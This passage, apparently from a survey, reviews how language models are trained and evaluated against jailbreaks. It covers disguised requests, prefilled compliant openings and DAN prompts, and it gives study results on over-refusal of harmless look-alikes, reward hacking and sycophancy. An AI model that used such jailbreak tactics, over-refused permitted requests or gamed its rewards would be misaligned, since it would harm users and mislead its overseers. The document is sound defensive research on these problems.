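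Judges also make plain mistakes. *GuidedBench* (2025) lists several kinds of answer that can fool them, including those where the model agrees to help but then refuses without having given anything useful, and those where it gives general advice but leaves out every key step. People also differ on what counts as a success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer only if it is relevant, correct, properly ordered and complete enough to use.

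Disguised prompts make answers harder to judge. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people labelled 850 answers, mostly to jailbreaks. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, matched the majority label on 99% of answers to ordinary instructions, but only 50% of answers to PAIR attacks and 64% of answers overall. WildGuard, a classifier from Ai2 whose training data includes WildTeaming rewrites, matched it on 88.5% overall, but wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless answers.

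Gupta and colleagues take the majority verdict of WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and a third classifier, MD-Judge, because single classifiers make idiosyncratic errors on the long role-play prompts that dominate WildJailbreak. If each judge errs with probability e and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³.

If three judges were each wrong 15% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time. WildGuard detects refusals on its own, since refusals are more regular.

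But judges' errors aren't independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave under several attacks. It then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3. On a balanced subset, the judges did little better than chance. For several of the harmful requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so taking a majority vote would not have helped. The result understates the judges' everyday accuracy, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. But a developer searching for successful jailbreaks will be working with the same kind of flagged answers.

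The choice of judge can change a result considerably. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of jailbreaks that run over several turns, reports that attack success rates differed by about 30% between two recent judges on two of the models tested.

### How far people agree

Human labels are the usual standard, but people don't always agree either. In *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), three annotators labelled each of 1,725 prompts and answers, including rewrites made with WildTeaming's method. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 on whether the answer was a refusal, 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful. In *Say It Differently* (2025), two experts labelled answers to stylistically reworded requests and reached 0.94 on a related two-rater measure, so a clear rubric and trained raters may help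 a lot.

None of these raters judged whether a rewrite kept the intent of the original request. A rewrite that asks for a different harm still counts as harmful, so the raters could agree perfectly on harmfulness without detecting the change.

Rao and colleagues also audited 500 of the GPT-4 labels behind their training data. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 92% of labels for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for answer harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure for relabelling samples from nine safety datasets. Three models labelled each sample independently, and the researchers accepted a label only when all three agreed on both the verdict and the type of harm. The models agreed on 20,133 samples, and human experts decided the rest. Requiring all three models to agree is stricter than taking a majority vote, but it doesn't catch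 errors that all three share.

Wrong labels also affect the tests. The HaloGuard developers reviewed their classifier's remaining errors on public benchmarks and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it had apparently missed were harmless prompts with the wrong label, though they had an obvious interest in that conclusion. WildTeaming's test set of 210 harmless look-alikes has more reliable labels because at least three people judged each prompt harmless, but the look-alikes in its training set had no such review.

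### When context changes the right answer

A rewrite can ask for exactly the same thing as the original and still deserve a different answer. For each harmful subcategory, the HaloGuard pipeline generates a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but an educational, journalistic, defensive or clinical purpose. WildTeaming uses similar purposes as disguises. In several of its ivory rewrites, the requester poses as a journalist, and the method treats these rewrites as harmful. A model trained on both kinds of data could learn conflicting lessons about whether a journalistic purpose is a reason to answer or a trick.

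Looking at what the answer would contain resolves many of these cases. A journalist may need to know how the ivory trade works, but probably doesn't need a list of shops that trade ivory without checking that it's legal. This test doesn't resolve dual-use requests, where a legitimate user and a criminal need the same information and the model can't check who is asking.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that HarmBench's creators avoided this problem by removing "dual-intent" requests, which had plausible harmless uses. It is safer to assume that variants of the remaining requests should also be refused, but training only on these leaves out the difficult cases.

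WildJailbreak's direct requests are less clearly harmful. In one of the paper's examples of a harmful request, a user describes having symptoms and asks whether they have a psychotic disorder. A chatbot shouldn't diagnose that person, but a refusal seems a poor answer to someone who may need help. An intent check would approve any faithful rewrite of this request, because it only compares the rewrite with the original and doesn't test whether the original should be refused.

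## What the model is trained to say to the rewritten request

Once a rewritten request has passed the checks, the developer needs a target answer for it. The model should refuse it, as it should the direct request, but the developer still has to choose the wording. That can come from a stock refusal, another model, the model's own refusal of the direct request, or answers the model writes during training. The choice affects how well the refusal holds up under attack and how much of its other ability the model keeps.

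### A stock refusal

The simplest target is one short sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It fits every variant and needs no second model. However, in its review of earlier work, *Safety for Whom?* notes that training on short templated refusals can substantially damage the reasoning of models that reason at length before answering, even though it can restore refusal.

The model also learns less from a stock refusal than its length suggests. Suppose the refusal is 12 tokens long, and the model currently gives the first token a probability of 0.2 and each later token 0.99, because the rest is a familiar phrase. In the supervised loss, the first token contributes −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the other eleven together contribute about 0.11. Around 94% of the loss comes from the first token, so the model mostly learns to begin the refusal.

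Attackers can sometimes choose how the model's reply begins. Some systems let users write its first words, which is called prefilling, and some jailbreak tactics ask the model to start with a ready-made sentence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) therefore separates the ability to open with a refusal from the ability to refuse after a compliant opening, which it calls recovery.

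One test of recovery used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after an earlier defence had fine-tuned it to refuse attacked prompts. The model refused far less often when it had to continue from the first few tokens of 59 compliant answers. A model can have this weakness and still look safe. Let r(x̃, w) be the probability that a model ends up refusing a disguised request x̃ when its reply so far is w. A model could open with a refusal 99% of the time but never recover from a compliant opening, so that r(x̃, w) = 0 whenever w is compliant. It would then give harmful answers 1% of the time when it wrote its own opening, and 100% of the time when an attacker wrote a compliant one for it.

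The researchers proved that training on fixed refusals doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from a compliant opening. Two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from a given opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions at different points in a reply can vary independently. In a real network, these predictions depend on the same weights, so learning to refuse at the start may also help the model recover later in the reply.

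Fixed answers can teach a model to recover from a compliant opening if the training data includes such openings. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, generated 23 prefilled openings for each harmful request and trained models to give their normal refusal anyway. Averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, prefilling raised the compliance rate by 44 percentage points before training and by zero afterwards.

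### A refusal from another model

GPT-3.5 wrote WildJailbreak's refusals, with instructions to refuse the direct request while being as helpful as possible. The refusals vary with the subject, so a model can't memorise them as one phrase. They also don't address the disguise, so a request for phishing help disguised as a screenplay gets a refusal that discusses only phishing. This may read oddly, but it teaches the model that the screenplay makes no difference.

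Answers borrowed from existing datasets also need checking. One existing collection of general training data contained answers that refused at first and then complied. The dataset leaves out that collection's examples with refusal wording, because a model can't learn to refuse coherently from contradictory answers.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* describes two ways that even good answers can become stale. Specification staleness occurs when the developer's rules change and the old answers teach an outdated policy. If the answers come from a weaker model, training a newer model to imitate them may make the newer model worse, which the paper calls capability staleness.

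For reasoning models, the borrowed target can include the reasoning that leads to the refusal. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such datasets. SafeChain has 40,000 safe answers with reasoning from a stronger model, and STAR-1 has 1,000 that a model wrote with reference to a safety policy and a judge then filtered. These examples show the model being trained how to reach the verdict, but they also make it imitate another model's way of reasoning. Fu and colleagues see this imitation as one cause of the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training.

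### The model's own refusal of the direct request

If a model already refuses the direct request, its refusal can serve as the training target for the jailbreak-style version. This is consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a rewritten prompt the same way it already answers the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compares two methods, one that trains on the model's outputs and one that trains on its internal activations.

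For the output version, the researchers give the starting model the direct request x and save its answer y. They then fine-tune the model to produce y in response to the wrapped request x̃. The loss is

L_output = −Σ log p(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where y comes from the starting model's answer to x.

The training uses the ordinary supervised loss and changes only the source of the answer. If the developer's policy changes and the model's plain refusals change with it, the developer can generate new targets without rewriting a dataset by hand.

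The researchers train only on the 830 to 1,330 pairs that pass the filter described earlier, in which the model refuses the plain request but answers the rewritten one. They leave out pairs where the model refuses both requests, because there is little to correct, and pairs where it answers both, because there is no refusal to copy.

The activation version doesn't use answers at all. As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network adds to it. Write h(x̃) for these numbers on the wrapped prompt and h₀(x) for the starting model's numbers on the plain one. Training minimises the average squared distance between them,

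L_activation = mean over positions t and layers l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(x̃) − h₀,ₜ,ₗ(x)‖²,

while the second term stays fixed. In effect, the model learns to process the request as though the wrapper were absent.

The activation version requires matching tokens in the two prompts. The researchers compare only the longest stretch of text that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. This suits a wrapper placed in front of an unchanged request. A free rewrite, such as the film-festival prompt, may share almost nothing with the direct request except the marker at the end, which leaves far fewer tokens to compare. The output version doesn't require matching tokens in the prompts.

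They also tried preference training on the same pairs, with the model's reply to the plain request as the preferred answer and its reply to the wrapped request as the rejected one. This pushes the model towards its own refusal and also away from the harmful answer it currently gives.

The table shows results on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning mode off. ClearHarm is a set of clearly harmful requests, which the researchers put into jailbreaks. WildGuardTest supplied human-labelled jailbreak attempts. The last row shows the results when the training targets were refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

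| Training | Attack success on ClearHarm | Attack success on WildGuardTest | Average attack success | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak look-alikes answered | Average harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 57.5% | 89.5% | 98.1% | 93.8% |
| Consistency of outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| Consistency of activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 81.4% | 95.2% | 88.3% |
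| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 83.7% | 63.8% | 73.8% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 12.6% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 85.1% |

Training on outputs removed about nine-tenths of the successful attacks, but over-refusal rose from about 6% to about 25%. The researchers had left out harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal. Milder settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. The harmless test sets were small, with 86 and 105 prompts, so the 75.5% average has a 95% confidence interval of 66.5% to 83.8%. Some of the jailbreak types in the test were also used in training.

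The activation version was weaker against jailbreaks but had less effect on harmless prompts. On Gemma 3 27B, it cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 56.3% without increasing over-refusal. Its effect varied a lot between models, and on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, attack success fell from 54.4% to 16.9%. Training Gemini on both losses did no better than training on outputs alone.

The two versions also produced different kinds of refusal. When a jailbreak asked Gemini to play a boastful expert, the model trained on outputs declined in standard language, while the model trained on activations stayed in character but gave no usable instructions. The researchers suggest that copying specific tokens makes a model's answers less varied.

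### Fresh answers and old ones

The jailbreak results give only mixed support to the argument for using the model's own answers because they are fresh. On Gemma 3 4B, training on refusals from the older Gemma 2 cut attack success on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, while training on the model's own refusals cut it to 33.7%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fresh refusals gave the lower attack success rate.

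In all three comparisons, on two Gemma 3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the training that resulted in fewer successful attacks also resulted in more refusals of harmless prompts. So the old and fresh answers may have moved the models to different points on the same tradeoff between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, with the age of the answers making little difference.

MMLU, a general knowledge test, gives a clearer sign of lost ability. In all three comparisons, models trained on refusals from the previous generation of models scored lower than models trained on fresh ones, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, so a developer who reuses such refusals may lose little. Answers from a much weaker model can do more damage. When the researchers used the same approach to stop models from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%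 with old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 89.1% with fresh answers.

### A later test with weaker results

Gautam and colleagues applied the output version to five open models in 2026 and found almost no benefit against jailbreaks. Average attack success rose from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm and from 23% to 25% on held-out WildJailbreak requests, and stayed at 23% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests.

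Two of the models also appear in the 2025 study, and the contrast is large:

| Model | ClearHarm attack success, 2025 study | ClearHarm attack success, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% before, 33.7% after | 51% before, 61% after |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% before, 11.0% after | 49% before, 51% after |

The two tests were not equally hard, since the starting rates differed. For training, Gautam and colleagues started from 400 WildJailbreak requests with four wrappers each, and the filter left between 65 and 175 requests per model. They trained an adapter, a small add-on to the network, while the 2025 researchers updated the attention weights directly and searched for a good learning rate. Any of these differences could explain the weaker result, so a developer probably can't rely on the 2025 figures without testing their own model and data.

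Oddly, training Gemma-3-27B on jailbreaks reduced other failures without making the model better at refusing wrapped requests. The model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, and prefilled openings raised its compliance by 34 percentage points instead of 52.

Gautam and colleagues also tried a loss that matches the model's attention (how much each token draws on the others) between the plain and wrapped prompts. It lowered average attack success to 27% on ClearHarm and 16% on JailbreakBench. But on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything at the start, attack success on ClearHarm rose from 6% to 27%.

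### Answers that the model samples during training

Han and colleagues also want the model to treat a jailbreak as it treats the direct request, but they don't prepare the answers in advance. Their method, on-policy consistency training, uses two copies of the model. The student sees the jailbreak-style variant x̃ and writes an answer. The teacher, which stays frozen, sees the direct request x and computes how probable each token of the student's answer would be in reply to that. For each token yₜ, the method calculates

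δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Training reduces the average of δₜ over the student's own answers. This average is called the reverse KL divergence. It is zero when the two copies make the same predictions, and it is large when the student often writes tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

Take the first token of the reply to the film-festival request, and suppose for simplicity that only "Sure" and "Sorry" are possible. The student, which sees the screenplay framing, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6. The teacher, which sees a plain request for a phishing script, gives it 0.01. If the student writes "Sure", then

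δ = ln 0.6 − ln 0.01 ≈ 4.09,

and the large positive value makes "Sure" less likely next time. If the student writes "Sorry", which it does with probability 0.4, then δ = ln 0.4 − ln 0.99 ≈ −0.91, and "Sorry" becomes more likely. The average is 0.6 × 4.09 + 0.4 × (−0.91), or about 2.09. Training continues to push until the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A prepared refusal would have much the same effect on this first token, since it would also make "Sorry" more likely. The methods differ later in the reply, for example after the student has written "Sure, here is the scene". No prepared refusal starts like that, so offline training, in which all the answers are written before training begins, has no example of what should come next. The on-policy method compares the two copies at that point, because the student wrote those words itself.

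Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and their jailbreak-style variants. They compared the method with offline training on the model's own refusals, which is the output version of consistency training. The static test used one fixed jailbreak for each of 100 other requests. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. The attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts on each of 83 requests, and it received the model's replies and scores as it went. The attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked.

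| Model | Static: untrained | Static: offline | Static: on-policy | Adaptive: untrained | Adaptive: offline | Adaptive: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports inconsistent results for the offline method in the adaptive test. The abstract gives an average defence rate of 87%, equivalent to 13% attack success. The introduction instead says the attacker succeeded on 87% of requests, apparently mistaking the defence rate for the attack success rate, and the results section gives an average attack success of 5%. The table above uses the appendix figures, which are listed separately for each model with confidence intervals. They average 9.6% for the offline method and 0.4% for the on-policy one.

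An attacker that could adjust to the model succeeded on 14 of the 83 requests against offline-trained Qwen3-4B and on none against the on-policy version, although the two methods looked about equally good on the static test. The attacker was a model with only seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better against both.

### What the training did to other abilities

The offline method's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b came from a badly damaged model. After training, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 62.6% to 3.5%. Its score fell from 90.6% to 6.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 74.1% to 10.2% on a strict test of following instructions. Random guessing would score about 25% on GPQA-Diamond because each question has four options, so a model scoring 3.5% is mostly not giving usable answers and can hardly help an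 attacker.

After on-policy training, gpt-oss-20b scored 57.6%, 88.4% and 62.1% on the three tests, but Qwen3-8B fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on the science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% in mathematics. The offline version of Qwen3-8B did even worse on science, at 16.7%, but about the same in mathematics. The paper's title claims minimal capability degradation, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of about 20 points on two tests.

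The comparison may also be unfair to the offline method. In the jailbreak experiments, Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for the offline method as for the on-policy method, and they trained gpt-oss-20b for nine passes through the offline data, compared with five through the on-policy data. A lower learning rate and fewer passes might have preserved more of the model's ability. However, in separate experiments on agreement with users' opinions, the offline method used a lower learning rate and only one pass, and gpt-oss-20b still lost 15 to 35 points on the three tests.

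Those separate experiments suggest another possible cause of the collapse in jailbreak training. Some prepared answers for gpt-oss-20b had lost their reasoning section, and training on them taught the model to skip reasoning, which made its performance collapse. The researchers removed those examples from that dataset. Short refusals in jailbreak training could conceivably have a similar effect, but nobody has shown that they caused the collapse.

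On-policy training takes more computation because the student must generate several new answers to each prompt. The three on-policy jailbreak runs took about 16 hours in total, compared with about 0.3 hours for the three offline runs.

Other work supports the idea that the model's own current answers make better training material. Fu and colleagues used SafeChain prompts to compare three kinds of target on five reasoning models: answers from a stronger external model, fixed answers the model had written earlier, and new answers the model wrote during training. The new answers gave the best tradeoff between safety and reasoning, with the largest gains on the smallest models.

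Their explanation is that a few tokens determine whether the model refuses. They compared a small model with a copy of itself that had safety instructions, and measured how much the two differed at each token of the model's harmful answers. The difference was greatest in the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. Supervised training on a full answer gives every token equal weight in the loss, including many that have nothing to do with refusing. Training a student to match a teacher has little effect where the two already agree, so most of the correction falls on the tokens that determine whether the model complies.

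Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a similar teacher and student, but they generate new attacks against the student as it improves and train only on the answers that a judge labels harmful. They also train the student to stay close to the starting model on ordinary conversations. On Qwen2.5-14B, their method led to more refusals after compliant openings than the earlier defence, at every opening length they tried. On two models it also let fewer attacks through. Some over-refusal remained even with the ordinary conversations.

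### Answers that help in part

Some disguised requests have a better safe answer than a refusal. A model could respond to the film-festival prompt with a scene that shows how a scammer creates urgency, without any dialogue that a real scammer could reuse. Under refusal training, this answer would count as a mistake because it isn't a refusal.

Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues developed at OpenAI, would reward it. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to the severity of the harm, and rewards safe answers for helping the user, either directly or by pointing them towards a safe alternative. This suits dual-use requests because the model no longer has to classify a whole request as good or bad.

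The approach made models safer on dual-use prompts and considerably more helpful, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the refusal-trained o3. Their remaining failures were also less severe. The controlled experiments are the better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals to answers that explain the problem and offer safer options. Its own, more conservative approach keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

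Partial answers make the training data harder to check. A simple classifier can recognise most refusals, but deciding whether a scene contains anything a fraudster could use requires a judge that understands the harm. Judges often get this wrong, as the human labels for disguised requests showed. A mistaken judge could reward answers that reveal too much, a risk that stock refusals avoid. For a request with no legitimate use, the small gain in helpfulness may not be worth that risk.

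### When the model doesn't already refuse

Both kinds of consistency training depend on the model's existing behaviour. If the model answers the direct request, the method would teach it to answer the disguised version too. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* acknowledges that its methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so it filters out requests that the model answers when asked directly. Han and colleagues note that their training signal gets worse if no version of the prompt makes the teacher behave correctly.

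This leaves out the requests for which the model has the most to learn. A developer first has to teach the model to refuse those, for example through ordinary refusal training. Consistency training can also spread mistaken refusals. If a model wrongly refuses someone who describes symptoms and asks whether they have a psychotic disorder, training on rewrites of that question will teach it to refuse however the person asks.

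Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the behaviour being copied is bad. They fine-tuned open models to have specific faults, then applied seven consistency methods. The output and activation versions sharply reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored. Other models had been trained to agree with users on examples where the user's answer was always correct, and they went on to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training made these models confirm wrong answers more often, by 10.0 percentage points on average with the output version and 18.8 with the activation version.

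The researchers attribute this to the models' plain answers, which often contained the fault already. The output version's results were uneven, with the fault becoming less common in 7 of its 20 runs. The researchers also scored models on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. None of this training was aimed at refusing harmful requests, so the results don't show that jailbreak training would have the same effect, but they do suggest rechecking ordinary refusals afterwards.

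Target answers that work well for one purpose can make a model more vulnerable to attack. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm and keep helping when a user repeatedly rejected its work. Attack success on ClearHarm then rose from 49% to 87%, presumably because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should stop.

Extra instructions can get the teacher to refuse requests that it would not refuse on its own. ThinkSafe, an earlier method that *Safety for Whom?* uses as its starting point, tells the model to refuse, keeps the answers that a safety classifier accepts, and trains on them without the instruction. Akhondzadeh and colleagues can tell their teacher that the request is harmful, in an instruction the student never sees, but they still drop any request that the teacher answers.

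The instruction has to make the model answer safely, and Fu and colleagues measure this before training. Their teacher flip rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. If an instruction changed the answers to 300 of 1,000 harmful requests from unsafe to safe, its flip rate would be 30%. They searched 30 candidate instructions and trained with three whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In each of three models, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training, with no matching rise in over-refusal. The flip rate is a promising guide for choosing an instruction, but three instructions per model are too few to establish a firm rule.

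*EOPSA* (2026) describes two problems with giving the teacher an instruction when it scores the student's answers during training. If an answer is already well into harmful material, the teacher may stop correcting it, since even a cautious model can continue a harmful answer once it has begun. The instruction also changes the teacher's style, so the student is partly trained to copy the teacher's wording rather than its refusal.

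*PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the teacher a written safety policy instead of simply telling it to refuse. On three models, the trained student gave no harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and answered more of the harmless prompts in XSTest than models trained with other methods. Because AdvBench requests are not disguised, the AdvBench result alone is only weak evidence of how the student would respond to jailbreak-style variants.

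*SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher so strongly towards refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions from AlpacaEval. On all four models tested, the student still learned to refuse from this teacher without picking up its over-refusal. However, AlpacaEval consists of everyday tasks that mostly don't sound risky. Harmless look-alikes would be a harder test because they share the form of the prompts that the student has learned to refuse.

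## Mixing direct, rewritten, harmful and harmless examples

Once the rewritten requests have target answers, the developer has to decide which other examples to mix with them, and in what proportions. *WildTeaming at Scale* provides the most complete public evidence on this. It trained otherwise identical models on different parts of WildJailbreak.

### The WildJailbreak experiment

The researchers began with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no chat or safety training. They fine-tuned it on about 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each of its four types. The general examples came from Tulu2Mix, a collection for teaching models to follow instructions. The researchers had removed the refusals from this collection, so the model learned to refuse almost entirely from WildJailbreak.

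They then repeated the training, leaving out some of the four types of examples. The table gives the attack success rate on direct requests from HarmBench and on held-out jailbreak-style variants, and the refusal rate on held-out harmless look-alikes. Lower is better in every column.

| Safety data added | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, variants | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
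| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Direct only (harmful and harmless) | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Rewritten only (harmful and harmless) | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only (direct and rewritten) | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Rewritten harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Only the full mixture does well in all three columns. Its 3.1% is for HarmBench's standard requests. The figure was 9.1% when the researchers also included requests for copyrighted text and requests that depend on a supplied context.

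### Variants add to direct requests and don't replace them

The model trained only on direct prompts refused nearly all direct requests but gave harmful answers to 57.5% of the disguised variants. The model trained without safety data gave harmful answers to 71.0% of them, so training on tens of thousands of plain refusals added fairly little protection against disguised requests.

Training on rewritten prompts transferred better in the other direction, though 20.8% of direct requests still got through. This seems surprising, since a plain request for a phishing script should be easier to recognise than the same request disguised as a screenplay. One possible reason is that the model partly learned to refuse prompts because of their disguise, which direct requests lack. The table offers some support for this. Adding harmless look-alikes to the harmful variants cut attack success on direct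 requests from 32.1% to 20.8%, even though the look-alikes are paired with helpful answers. With look-alikes in the data, the disguise no longer predicts whether to refuse, so the model has to rely more on what the prompt asks for. But this is a single comparison, and the paper's tables give no margins of error.

The partial mixtures also contained less safety data than the full one, which could have explained their weaker results. Another set of runs rules this out by giving every model 60,000 safety examples and half the general data. Attack success was still 57.0% on variants after training on direct prompts alone, and 15.7% on direct requests after training on rewritten prompts alone. With the full mixture, attack success was 2.5% on direct requests and 2.3% on variants.

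*WildGuard* reports a similar result for its classifier of the same name. Leaving jailbreak-style prompts out of the training data lowered the classifier's F1 score on such prompts by 8.4 points (F1 is scored out of 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms). Leaving out the machine-written direct prompts lowered its scores by 2.5 to 3.7 points on public tests of prompt harm and on detecting refusals.

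*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports a related limit on training with explicitly harmful examples. At first, adding them made the model safer on both explicitly and implicitly harmful requests. With more of them, the model kept improving on explicit requests but stopped improving on implicit ones.

### What harmless look-alikes do

The model trained only on harmful examples had the lowest attack success on variants, at 0.2%, but it also refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. Every jailbreak-shaped prompt in its safety data had a refusal as the answer. If a dataset has h harmful variants and b harmless look-alikes, the share of jailbreak-shaped prompts that the model should refuse is

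h / (h + b).

In the harmful-only data, 100% of the disguised requests are harmful, so a model can handle every safety example correctly by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, without examining the request inside. With 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless disguised requests, the share is 50%, and the disguise alone doesn't predict whether the model should refuse.

A combined score can hide this failure. The researchers averaged the share of variants that the model handled safely and the share of look-alikes that it answered:

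score = [(100 − attack success on variants) + (100 − refusal of look-alikes)] / 2.

The harmful-only model scores (99.8 + 45.6) / 2 = 72.7, and the direct-only model scores (42.5 + 98.8) / 2, or about 70.7. The scores are close, but the harmful-only model refuses most harmless look-alikes, while the direct-only model answers most harmful variants. Both scores are poor, since a model that always refused or always answered would score 50. The full mixture scores 98.4.

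XSTest, the usual over-refusal test, would also have missed the problem. The harmful-only model refused 10.0% of the test's safe prompts, compared with 8.4% for the model without safety data. XSTest prompts are short and direct, so they don't test whether a model has learned to refuse role play or fictional settings. A developer who trains on variants needs to test on harmless look-alikes, as *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* does with prompts from WildJailbreak.

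*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that training on harmful examples alone leads to over-refusal, but its figures show this clearly only for rewritten examples. The model trained on direct harmful requests refused only 2.0% of harmless look-alikes and 10.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. The general training data presumably included many ordinary questions but few harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

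Training on look-alikes also makes newer models refuse fewer of them, though the reduction is less complete. Gupta and colleagues found that two Llama 3 models trained only on harmful variants refused 74% to 94% of look-alikes. Mixing in an equal number of look-alikes reduced this to 30% to 72%.

### Jailbreaks that people wrote

The 1.7% attack success rate on variants is less impressive than it looks, because the test variants came from the same pipeline as the training data. The model had been trained on tens of thousands of prompts that used the same tactics and were rewritten by the same kind of model.

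A better test used DAN prompts, human-written jailbreaks named after the phrase "Do Anything Now" that typically tell the model to play an AI without rules. The researchers combined known DAN templates with HarmBench requests to make 300 test prompts. These attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time against the model trained on the full mixture, compared with 49.7% against a model trained on the original Tulu2Mix, which included some refusals. The fairer baseline is a model trained on the same general data without those refusals, against which 66.0% succeeded. Adding WildJailbreak to that data therefore stopped nearly four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

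Training on DAN prompts with the same general data brought attack success down only to 27.3%. This suggests that training on a wide range of disguises works better than training on a collection of well-known ones. But the DAN test isn't entirely new to a model trained on WildJailbreak, because the tactics mined from chat logs include playing a rival chatbot with no rules. The test mostly measures whether the model recognises a familiar tactic in new wording.

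The DAN results suggest that harmless look-alikes also help the model resist jailbreaks, as well as preventing over-refusal. Attack success was 14.0% with the full mixture and 16.0% with only the rewritten prompts, harmful and harmless. Without harmless examples, it rose to 36.7% with all the harmful data and 44.3% with only the rewritten harmful prompts. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the gap. A mixture of only 2,000 examples, about 500 of each type, reached 33.7%, slightly better than the harmful-only model with up to 100,000 examples, although the smaller run also used half the general data. Without harmless look-alikes, a model may learn to identify jailbreaks by the style of WildTeaming's rewrites and so fail to recognise a DAN prompt as one.

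Older public safety data did much worse on direct requests. When the researchers added two well-known preference datasets and the DAN prompts to the general data, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 66.0%, higher than with no safety data. They suspect that the "preferred" answers in these datasets are better than the alternative but often not good enough to imitate.

### How much safety data the mixture needs

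To study scale, the researchers used 150,000 general examples and added up to 60,000 from WildJailbreak, in equal parts of the four types:

| Safety examples | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, variants | Look-alikes refused | Attack success, DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 72.5% | 0.4% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 33.7% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 24.7% |
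| 60,000 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 14.3% |

The first 2,000 examples produced most of the improvement. The researchers concluded that the model needed up to 60,000 to respond satisfactorily more than 95% of the time, counting both safe handling of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. On rewritten prompts alone, it passed 95% with 10,000 examples. The later examples were more useful against DAN prompts, where attack success fell by another ten points. A developer who tested only on WildTeaming's own variants might have stopped adding examples too early.

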